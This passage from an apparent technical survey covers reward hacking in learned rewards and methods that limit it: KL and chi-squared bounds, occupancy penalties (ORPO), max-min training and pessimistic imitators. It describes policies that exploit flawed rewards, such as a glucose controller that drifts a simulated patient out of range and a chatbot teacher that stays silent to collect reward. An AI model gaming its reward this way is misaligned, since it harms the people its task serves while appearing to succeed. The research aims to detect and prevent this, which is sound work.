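Ideally, the reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in familiar states, and zero in unfamiliar states. A policy that has drifted from the demonstrations then earns more reward by returning to them, whereas a plain clone has no incentive to return. This works only if the cloned policy is uniform over actions in unfamiliar states. Ordinary networks tend to choose extreme actions there, so Watson and colleagues designed a network that reverts to the uniform distribution.

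CSIL then trains the clone further by reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$, with a weaker penalty than it used to derive the reward. For a single decision, this only exaggerates the demonstrator's habits. In the four-action example, halving the penalty squares the demonstrator's probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The policy takes A 78% of the time and almost never takes D, but its true reward falls from 1.19 to 1.17 because it takes B less often. Any benefit has to come from tasks with many steps, where returning to familiar states matters.

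Training diverged when the method used a penalty that pulled the policy toward the uniform distribution, so Watson and colleagues replaced it with a KL penalty toward the clone. They also found that continuing to correct the reward with new data helped keep the policy from exploiting spurious values caused by the network's approximation errors.

In a small grid world with known dynamics, CSIL earned 0.257, compared with 0.200 for cloning and 0.266 for the expert. In another grid world, with a single goal and a forbidden state, CSIL earned 0.044 and the clone 0.002 after the experimenters added wind that was absent in training. With new trials in the simulator, CSIL also matched or beat cloning on robot-hand tasks, where several methods that update the reward and policy together struggled.

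CSIL's results were weaker offline, where it learned from demonstrations plus a separate log of other behavior. No method solved the walking tasks with few demonstrations. Watson and colleagues attribute this to a lack of overlap between the demonstrations and the log, which left most of the log without a useful reward signal. CSIL did reasonably well with more demonstrations, though partly because the initial cloned policy was already good.

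### What each method needs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that such constraints can reduce the amount of data needed. They combine a squared penalty on the reward with a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which may be a clone of the demonstrator. After $N$ expert episodes and $K$ new trials, the gap to the best solution shrinks roughly as $1/K + 1/N$, so halving it takes about twice as much data. At the usual rate, one over the square root of the amount of data, it would take four times as much.

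The result doesn't transfer directly to the offline setting because the algorithm adds a bonus to actions with uncertain values, to encourage the policy to try them, while offline methods penalize such actions. The gap also includes both penalties, and Zhou and colleagues stress that the same rate does not follow for the ordinary difference in return between expert and learner.

| Method | Where closeness enters | Data besides demonstrations | Dynamics model | New trials |
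|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | Reward, plus a cloning loss on the policy | Optional lower-quality log | Yes | No |
| Offline ML-IRL | Penalty added to the reward during policy training | Log that covers the expert's behavior | Yes | No |
| BiCQL-ML | Values | Optional wider log | No | Not for the reward; yes for the tested policies |
| Pessimistic policy step (Wu and colleagues) | Values | None at the start | No | Yes |
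| CSIL | Reward and policy | Other log, or new trials | No | Optional |
| Dual regularization (Zhou and colleagues) | Policy, plus a limit on the reward's size | None | No | Yes |

CLARE and Offline ML-IRL provide the most relevant evidence for a designer who has only a fixed log, since both trained their policies offline on rewards inferred from demonstrations. Both also depend on a dynamics model, and their final scores combine the effects of reward error, value error and model error. The designer therefore can't tell from a low score, such as CLARE's 623 on HalfCheetah, whether the policy exploited a bad reward or faithfully copied the wrong part of the log.

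## How much protection does closeness guarantee?

A mathematical bound can set an upper limit on how much true reward a policy loses to errors in the learned reward after moving a given distance from the demonstrator. A test score cannot separate this loss from losses with other causes.

If the learned reward predicts every candidate policy's true return to within $\epsilon$, switching to a policy with a higher predicted return lowers true return by at most $2\epsilon$, however far the new policy is from the demonstrator. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses this bound to justify an algorithm that accepts a new observation only if training on it would not lower the predicted return. But nobody can guarantee a small $\epsilon$ for a reward learned from demonstrations, because optimization may lead to policies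 very unlike the demonstrator. If the optimized policy stays close to the reference policy, the reward only needs to be accurate on average over the reference policy's behavior.

### Two limits on the growth of reward error

Let $e(a) = \hat r(a) - R(a)$ be the error in the learned reward for action $a$, and let $\bar e$ be its average under the reference policy. A policy's gain in true reward is its gain in learned reward minus the growth in its average error. That growth is

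$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \bar e = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\,\big(e(a)-\bar e\big)$$

The square roots cancel, and subtracting $\bar e$ inside the sum changes nothing because the differences in probability add up to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. So

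$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \bar e \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(e)}, \qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ also equals the average squared probability ratio under the reference, minus one. A quantilizer caps every ratio at $1/q$, so its chi-squared divergence is at most $1/q - 1$.

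In the four-action example, the error is 15 at D and zero elsewhere, so its variance under the demonstrator is about 0.225. At $\beta = 2$, the KL-penalized policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.116. Its average error can grow by at most 0.16 under the bound, and it actually grows by 0.08. At $\beta = 1$, the divergence is 1.56, of which D contributes 1.24. The bound is 0.59 and the actual growth is 0.53.

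The bound is exact when the error on each action is proportional to how much more likely the policy has made that action. Optimization pushes toward this pattern because it favors actions the learned reward overrates.

A similar limit holds for KL divergence, but it needs a stronger assumption about the error. The error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if, for every number $t$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(e-\bar e)}\big] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

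This means large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A normally distributed error satisfies the condition with $\sigma$ equal to its standard deviation, and any bounded error satisfies it with $\sigma$ at most half its range.

The derivation reuses the identity behind the best KL-penalized policy. That identity implies that the average of any function under $\pi$, minus the KL divergence, is at most the logarithm of the function's average exponential under the reference. Applying this to $t(e-\bar e)$ with $t > 0$ gives

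$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\bar e\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which makes the right side smallest, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\bar e \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for the reward instead of the error. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) gives a short, similar derivation.

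Because of the square root, the average error can grow by as much as $0.14\sigma$ even when the KL divergence is only 0.01.

Which limit is tighter depends on the error. In the four-action example, the smallest valid $\sigma$ is about 4.0, more than eight times the error's standard deviation of 0.47, because the error at D is rare but huge. At $\beta = 2$, the KL limit is therefore 1.27 and the chi-squared limit is 0.16. If the demonstrator took D once in a million choices instead of once in a thousand, the standard deviation would fall to 0.015, but $\sigma$ would fall only to about 2.9.

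KL gives a tighter limit than chi-squared when errors follow a bell curve. Suppose the new policy shifts that curve upward by two standard deviations. The KL divergence is then 2, which gives a limit of exactly two standard deviations, equal to the actual shift. The chi-squared divergence is 53.6, which gives a limit of 7.3 standard deviations. When very large errors are too common, no finite $\sigma$ exists and the KL limit gives no protection.

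### The same limits cap improvement

Both derivations still hold if the true reward replaces the error $e$, so a policy close to the reference can't be much better than the reference either. The demonstrator's true reward in the example has a standard deviation of 0.70, so the policy at $\beta = 2$ could gain at most 0.24. It actually gains 0.11. Always taking B would gain 0.81, but any policy that gains this much must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.36. Keeping the divergence below 0.1 would limit the gain to at most 0.22.

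Mroueh was explaining why, in earlier chatbot training experiments, a reward learned from preferences rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. For a given divergence, the cap on reward improvement depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, so a better training algorithm can't raise it. Mroueh also shows that the true reward improves less when the learned reward overrates the new policy's outputs.

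The cap on the rise in reward is fairly tight for the simple method of drawing $n$ actions from a clone and keeping the one with the highest reward. Under mild conditions, Mroueh proves that this method's KL divergence from the clone is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With 100 draws, this bound is 3.6, so the average of a normally distributed reward can rise by at most 2.7 standard deviations, and it actually rises by 2.5. With 1,000 draws, the cap is only 3.4 standard deviations.

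For the best KL-penalized policy, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the cap with an exact formula. In the notation used here, the gain in learned reward is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. At $\beta = 2$ in the example, the two divergences are 0.0495 and 0.0477, so the gain is 0.194. The gain in true reward depends on how the learned and true rewards vary together.

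### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this dependence into a guarantee. Let $c$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy, and assume it is positive. Let $\sigma_{\hat r}$ and $\sigma_R$ be the two rewards' standard deviations under that policy. $\Delta_{\hat r}$ and $\Delta_R$ are the new policy's gains over the reference in average learned and true reward per step. If the new policy never does anything that the reference never does, then

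$$\Delta_R \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_R}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\hat r}}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument. We standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then subtract $c$ times the true reward from the learned one. The difference has mean 0 and variance $1 + c^2 - 2c\cdot c = 1 - c^2$, so its average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$. This average equals $\Delta_{\hat r}/\sigma_{\hat r} - c\,\Delta_R/\sigma_R$, and rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

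In tasks with many steps, the averages and the chi-squared divergence are taken over occupancy measures, so they cover the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. The four-action example has only one decision, so its occupancy measure is just the policy's distribution over actions. The learned and true rewards in that example have a correlation of 0.744 and standard deviations of 0.611 and 0.696. The theorem guarantees an improvement when the learned gain, in standard deviations of the learned reward, exceeds 0.668 times the square root of the divergence. The gain is 0.318 against a threshold of 0.227 at $\beta = 2$, so improvement is guaranteed there, but at $\beta = 1$ the gain is 0.748 and the threshold is 0.835, so the guarantee does not apply.

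| $\beta$ | Chi-squared | Actual gain in true reward | Guaranteed by the theorem | Guaranteed by the error's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | +0.059 | +0.038 | +0.016 |
| 2 | 0.116 | +0.114 | +0.085 | +0.033 |
| 1 | 1.56 | −0.072 | −0.081 | −0.135 |
| 0.5 | 263 | −5.45 | −6.72 | −5.46 |

The last column subtracts the chi-squared limit on error growth from the gain in learned reward. Unlike the theorem, this calculation treats a harmless difference in units as error. For example, if the learned reward were exactly ten times the true reward, the correlation would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee the whole gain.

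A lower correlation $c$ weakens the theorem's guarantee, even though the theorem divides by $c$, because it also leaves less to divide. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-c^2})/c$ times the square root of the divergence. This factor is 0.45 for the example's correlation and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

The designer still has to know the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. They intend this for a reward fitted to ratings or comparisons. A log of demonstrations contains no true rewards, so the designer can't measure the error or the correlation from it. Even accurate labels might not be enough. In the example, if the log happened to lack D, a designer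 who labeled it would find a perfect correlation.

### When the guarantee can never be positive

A policy can improve both rewards even when the theorem guarantees no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every correlation between 0 and 1. Their construction for a correlation of 0.5 can be retold as a driving task. On two thirds of trips, the driver chooses between a careful route and a careless one, and the demonstrator picks each one half the time. On the remaining trips, fog leaves the driver no choice of route.

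| Trip | How often | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, careful route | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, careless route | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Fog | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always taking the careful route raises the true reward by 0.67 and the learned reward by 0.33, yet the theorem can't rule out a loss of 0.49. Fog accounts for half the variance of the learned reward and lowers its correlation with the true reward, even though the policy can't affect the weather.

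The same problem affects rewards learned from demonstrations, because the undetermined function $\Phi$ changes the reward at individual steps without changing which policy is best, and this changes the correlation. Suppose $\Phi$ adds variation that is unrelated to either reward and has ten times the learned reward's standard deviation. A correlation of 0.74 then falls to 0.07, and the guarantee can't be positive for any policy. Two equally good learned rewards can therefore have very different guarantees.

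Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, however low, there are tasks in which maximizing the guarantee leads to the best possible policy. So the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the theorem is useful. Maximizing the guarantee can at least avoid exploitation, because the reference policy is always an option and its guaranteed gain is zero.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

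Most of the penalties described so far compare action probabilities in each state. In tasks with many steps, two policies can be almost identical by this measure and still visit very different states.

Suppose a robot patrols a corridor next to a stairwell that it can't climb out of. At each step, the reference policy has a 1% chance of stepping into the stairwell, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence at each decision in the corridor is only 0.004. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time the robot spends at the bottom of the stairs rises from 50% to 66%.

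With a longer horizon (a discount factor of 0.999 and chances of 0.1% and 0.2%), the share at the bottom rises from 50% to 67%, almost the same change as before, but the divergence per decision is a tenth as large. If the learned reward is mistakenly one point per step higher at the bottom than in the corridor, $\beta$ has to exceed about 130 with the shorter horizon, and about 1,300 with the longer one, for the penalty to outweigh the gain in learned reward. The chi-squared divergence between the *state* occupancies is about 0.11 in both cases.

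Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Their result covers any penalty that is an increasing function of a divergence between action distributions, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. For any such penalty, and any correlation between 0 and 1 between the learned and true rewards, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference. Their proof also uses a policy that doubles a small chance of moving to a bad state. The learned reward is wrong about that state, but the overall correlation stays positive because the learned reward is right about other states that the policy can't affect.

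Their blood glucose simulator shows the effect in a more realistic task. The proxy reward prioritizes lowering the cost of insulin, so a policy whose actions stay close to the reference policy's tends to give slightly less insulin each time. Over many doses, the simulated patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The two kinds of closeness are the same when each episode has only one decision, as when a chatbot writes a single answer and the designer treats it as one action. For KL, they are still the same if every word is treated as a separate action, because only one sequence of words can produce each partial text. This equivalence fails once other people or software respond between the model's actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues expected it to fail for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

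### Testing occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm called **ORPO** (occupancy-regularized policy optimization) to test their theorem. No formula gives the occupancy measure of a neural policy in a complex simulator, so the algorithm estimates the difference between two occupancy measures with a classifier. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy in the simulator.
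2. Train a network, the *discriminator*, to tell which policy produced each state and action. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.
3. Subtract a charge from the proxy reward at each step, proportional to the ratio for chi-squared or to its logarithm for KL.
4. Update the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward.

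Chi-squared penalizes large departures from the reference much more heavily than KL does. If the new policy does something 36 times as often as the reference, the chi-squared penalty is proportional to 36 and the KL penalty to about 3.6, the natural log of 36.

ORPO was tested in the same five environments and with the same hand-written and preference-based rewards that had led to exploitation without a constraint. The table gives the true reward.

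| Environment | Reference | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action | not run |
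| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which reuses these methods as baselines, also tunes them with privileged access to the true reward. The figures therefore measure what each penalty could achieve with ideal tuning.

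Glucose control gives the clearest evidence for occupancy penalties. Unconstrained training scored −599, compared with −72.6 for the reference policy. Action penalties prevented most of that loss, but none of the 21 tested combinations of divergence and strength beat the reference policy. Occupancy penalties came close to the score of a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic control, however, action penalties achieved most of the possible improvement.

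In the pandemic task, every method missed most of the possible improvement. Penalizing only the states visited, not the actions, did somewhat better, with a best score of −10.24, but a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The proxy reward omits political costs, which may explain some of that gap.

The chatbot results isolate the difference between chi-squared and KL, because the two kinds of closeness are equivalent in that setting. Chi-squared beat the reference at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, while KL beat it at two. Their best medians were similar, but KL was less reliable. With a language model as judge, answers from the chi-squared policies beat the reference's answers 52% to 54% of the time across the five runs, but one KL run won only 12% of the time.

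Too strong a penalty could also do harm. In glucose control, the policy trained with the strongest occupancy chi-squared penalty scored −113, much worse than the reference, although in theory a stronger penalty should bring the policy back to the reference. The theorem applies to the exact divergence, but the algorithm uses a discriminator's estimate of it and an imperfect optimizer.

ORPO also requires running each new policy to estimate its occupancy. An offline designer would have to estimate occupancy another way, as CLARE does with its dynamics model, and errors in that estimate would weaken the guarantee.

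### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

ORPO trains on the proxy reward and penalizes distance. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has correlation $c$ with the proxy and train the policy to do well on the worst of them. Write $g = \Delta_{\hat r}/\sigma_{\hat r}$ for the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations. They show that the worst case has a simple formula:

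$$\Delta_R \;\ge\; \sigma_R\left(c\,g - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}\right)$$

This guarantee is never weaker than the earlier theorem's. It accounts for the part of the divergence that the policy needed to gain $g$. No tighter bound is possible from the same information, because some reward with the given correlation and standard deviation attains this one.

In the four-action example at $\beta = 2$, the guaranteed gain is 0.109 and the actual gain is 0.114. The earlier theorem guaranteed a gain of 0.085. At $\beta = 1$, the guaranteed change is −0.078 and the actual change is −0.072. In the fog example, however, the formula still allows a loss of 0.33.

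Liu and colleagues tested their *max-min* algorithm in the same five environments. They also found that the original ORPO updated its discriminator too few times during training, so the policy still visited some states that the reference never visited. The worst-case figures below are gains over the reference, in standard deviations of the true reward, and exclude states and actions that the reference never visited.

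| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Chatbot | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomato grid | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

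Max-min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, by a huge margin in traffic and the pandemic. The two methods were comparable on the true reward. Max-min did better in the pandemic and slightly better in glucose control, while ORPO did better in the other three.

Every worst-case figure is negative, so none of these policies was guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, although nearly all of them did. Training therefore did not find the exact max-min solution, whose worst-case figure would be at least zero because keeping the reference policy gives zero.

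When Liu and colleagues tested different assumed correlations, assuming 0.1 left the policy's true reward below the reference policy's in all four environments where they report this test. In traffic it was −1,428, compared with the reference's −1,004. Assuming a correlation that is too low should be safe, because it only makes the policy more cautious. Unless the real correlations were below 0.1, errors in estimating occupancy and optimizing the policy must have outweighed the extra caution.

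A stronger assumption about the reward produced positive guarantees. In a second version of the algorithm, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This rules out many of the strange rewards that produce the worst case. The resulting policies had a guaranteed gain of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, and both also earned more true reward than the reference policy.

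Those guarantees hold only if the list of features is complete. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the worst case with the true reward's features, some of which were missing during training, the guaranteed gains became losses of 0.12 and 0.17.

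## When does a close policy still exploit the reward?

The guarantees for close policies depend on assumptions about the reward error and the reference policy. For instance, the KL limit on error growth assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. When such an assumption fails, a policy can stay close to its reference by the designer's measure and still exploit the reward.

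### Rare, hugely overrated outcomes

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Stock returns are an example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average learned reward while their KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

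Their proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the reference policy's reward exceeds it. The new policy exceeds the threshold with probability $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of outcomes on each side of the threshold. Its average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because it has moved a probability of nearly $c/t$ to outcomes worth at least $t$. The KL divergence is roughly

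$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,p_t}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the learned reward overrates an outcome by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for every $t$ above 1. With $c = 10$, the construction gives these policies:

| Threshold | Reference exceeds it | New policy exceeds it | Growth in average error | KL | Chi-squared |
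|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.002 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in $10^{21}$ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same method would cost about 10 nats at every one of these thresholds. (A *nat* is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

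The harm this does depends on what the overrated outcomes are. If the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, the policy in the first row can't change its expected value by more than 0.01, so the designer loses or gains very little even though the learned reward rises hugely. If instead half of each error is undeserved reward and half is harm that the learned reward misses, the learned reward rises by 7.5 in every row and the true reward falls by 7.5.

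Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. They add that using the KL divergence between occupancy measures doesn't remove the problem.

Training won't necessarily find such policies. With a heavy-tailed learned reward, the constant $Z$ in the formula for the best KL-penalized policy is infinite, so no policy is best, and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the learned reward and the divergence would probably both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about capping the divergence or repeatedly adjusting $\beta$ to hold it near a target. Under a cap, a policy can raise its score by making its rare overrated outcomes more extreme, and it can give up quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

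Clipping the learned reward to a fixed range also prevents the construction. But if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, clipping introduces a new error. For example, a stock-trading program would receive the same clipped reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to limit chi-squared divergence instead of KL. Among the policies in the table, chi-squared divergence increases as KL shrinks (last column). The errors in this example have a variance of 0.75, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence below 0.1 could raise its average error by at most 0.27. A quantilizer would also rule out the policies in the table, since the one in the first row makes the overrated outcomes ten million times as likely.

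Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a more general result for *Rényi divergence*,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$. Higher orders penalize large probability ratios more. For the policy in the first row, the divergence is 0.15 under KL and 11.5 at order 2. The guarantee covers tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1, which are heavy but lighter than the $1/t^3$ tail in the example. In language-model experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards or with attacks on the reward model through particular tokens, higher-order penalties kept the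 learned reward closer to the true one than KL did.

### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in favor of the KL penalty. They treat the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best KL-penalized policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Under these conditions, weakening the penalty enough can achieve any level of true reward, even though the learned reward is wrong.

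The result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But among outcomes with a learned reward above 6, fewer than one in a million has a true reward above 1, because a mediocre outcome with a large error is far more common than an excellent outcome. Selecting for ever higher learned reward therefore brings the average true reward back to zero.

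Independence is a strong assumption for a reward learned from demonstrations. Demonstrators avoid bad actions, so the log has the least data on the worst ones, and the reward's errors may be largest there. In the four-action example, the only error is on D, the worst action.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards, using two models that had learned from preferences, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) with each model and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

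They then searched for token sequences to which the larger model gave too high a reward. A policy that wrote the best one they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The heavy-tailed construction requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for little divergence.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed. None of the tested rewards were learned from demonstrations.

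### A reference that only approximates the demonstrator

The designer usually doesn't know the demonstrator's probabilities and has to measure closeness to a clone instead. In the four-action example, the clone gave D the wrong probability, which turned an improvement into exploitation. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable optimizer will find and exploit such mistakes, and that even an ideal imitator must make them.

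A policy can have a small KL divergence from a good clone of the demonstrator and still have a large one from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, while the clone and the optimized policy both take it 5% of the time. The policy's divergence from the clone is zero, and the demonstrator's divergence from the clone, which cloning minimizes, is only 0.05. But the policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

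Their main theorem concerns an imitator that uses Bayes' rule to weigh every computer program that might describe the demonstrator, and gives shorter programs more weight at the start. This is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized form of prediction that no computer can carry out. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well. Now write a second program that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, such as the first snowfall in the log, and from then on predicts behavior that nearly maximizes the learned reward.
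2. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a high-scoring policy. Suppose this takes 20 extra bits. The second program then starts with about one millionth of the first one's weight.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
4. When it does happen, the imitator still assigns about one millionth of its probability to reward-maximizing behavior. A policy that follows this behavior from then on has a total KL divergence of at most $20 \log 2$, or about 14 nats, however long it continues.

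The bound doesn't depend on the demonstrator's real habits, so it is the same even if the demonstrator would never behave that way. More data helps only by using up the simple new events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody trains imitators by Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of very careful, open-minded reasoning. They therefore see its failure as a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully. They also tested part of the argument on a real language model.

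### The silent teacher

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's reference policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. The researchers chose this reward by hand as something that might accompany good teaching but that nobody would want maximized.

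They first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed weight. Either the policy found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had learned too little.

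With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a long exchange of empty messages reliably earned reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. Later silences used little, because a language model that has just read several empty replies assigns a higher probability to another one. With 10 nats, the teacher could not stay silent throughout every exchange, but it used almost all of its budget in the attempt.

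Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare the transcripts. It judged the reference policy's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to always choosing behavior that had a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model imitates.

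They also lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which reduced the average divergence per token. Silences did not become less frequent, and under the 20-nat budget they became more frequent. A small average divergence per token can therefore be misleading.

The experiment shows that an optimizer can find a simple habit to which an imitator assigns low probability, switch to it once, and continue with little further divergence from the imitator. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which argues that reward-maximizing behavior requires especially little divergence because maximizing reward makes it simple. Silence was simple, but Cohen and colleagues don't claim it was simple for that reason. The result was also only bad teaching, as judged by a fairly weak model.

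### An imitator that assumes the least

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a *pessimistic* one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

Suppose a car reaches an unfamiliar junction, and two models of the driver remain plausible. One predicts a left turn with probability 0.9 and a right turn with probability 0.1, and the other predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The pessimistic imitator turns left with probability 0.2, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability of 0.7.

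If the set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Every probability ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large as it would be with the real demonstrator as the reference, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{pessimistic}}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{demonstrator}})$$

If the pessimistic imitator's set of models includes the correct one, any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The imitator then gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes, so a policy with finite divergence from the imitator never takes it either. The designer can make the chance of losing the correct model as small as desired by keeping more models, but a larger set disagrees more often, so the imitator asks for help more often.

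An earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time, but someone still has to answer them, and a designer working offline has only the log. The policy could refuse to act whenever it would otherwise ask for help, but this is hard in some situations, such as when a car is halfway through a junction.

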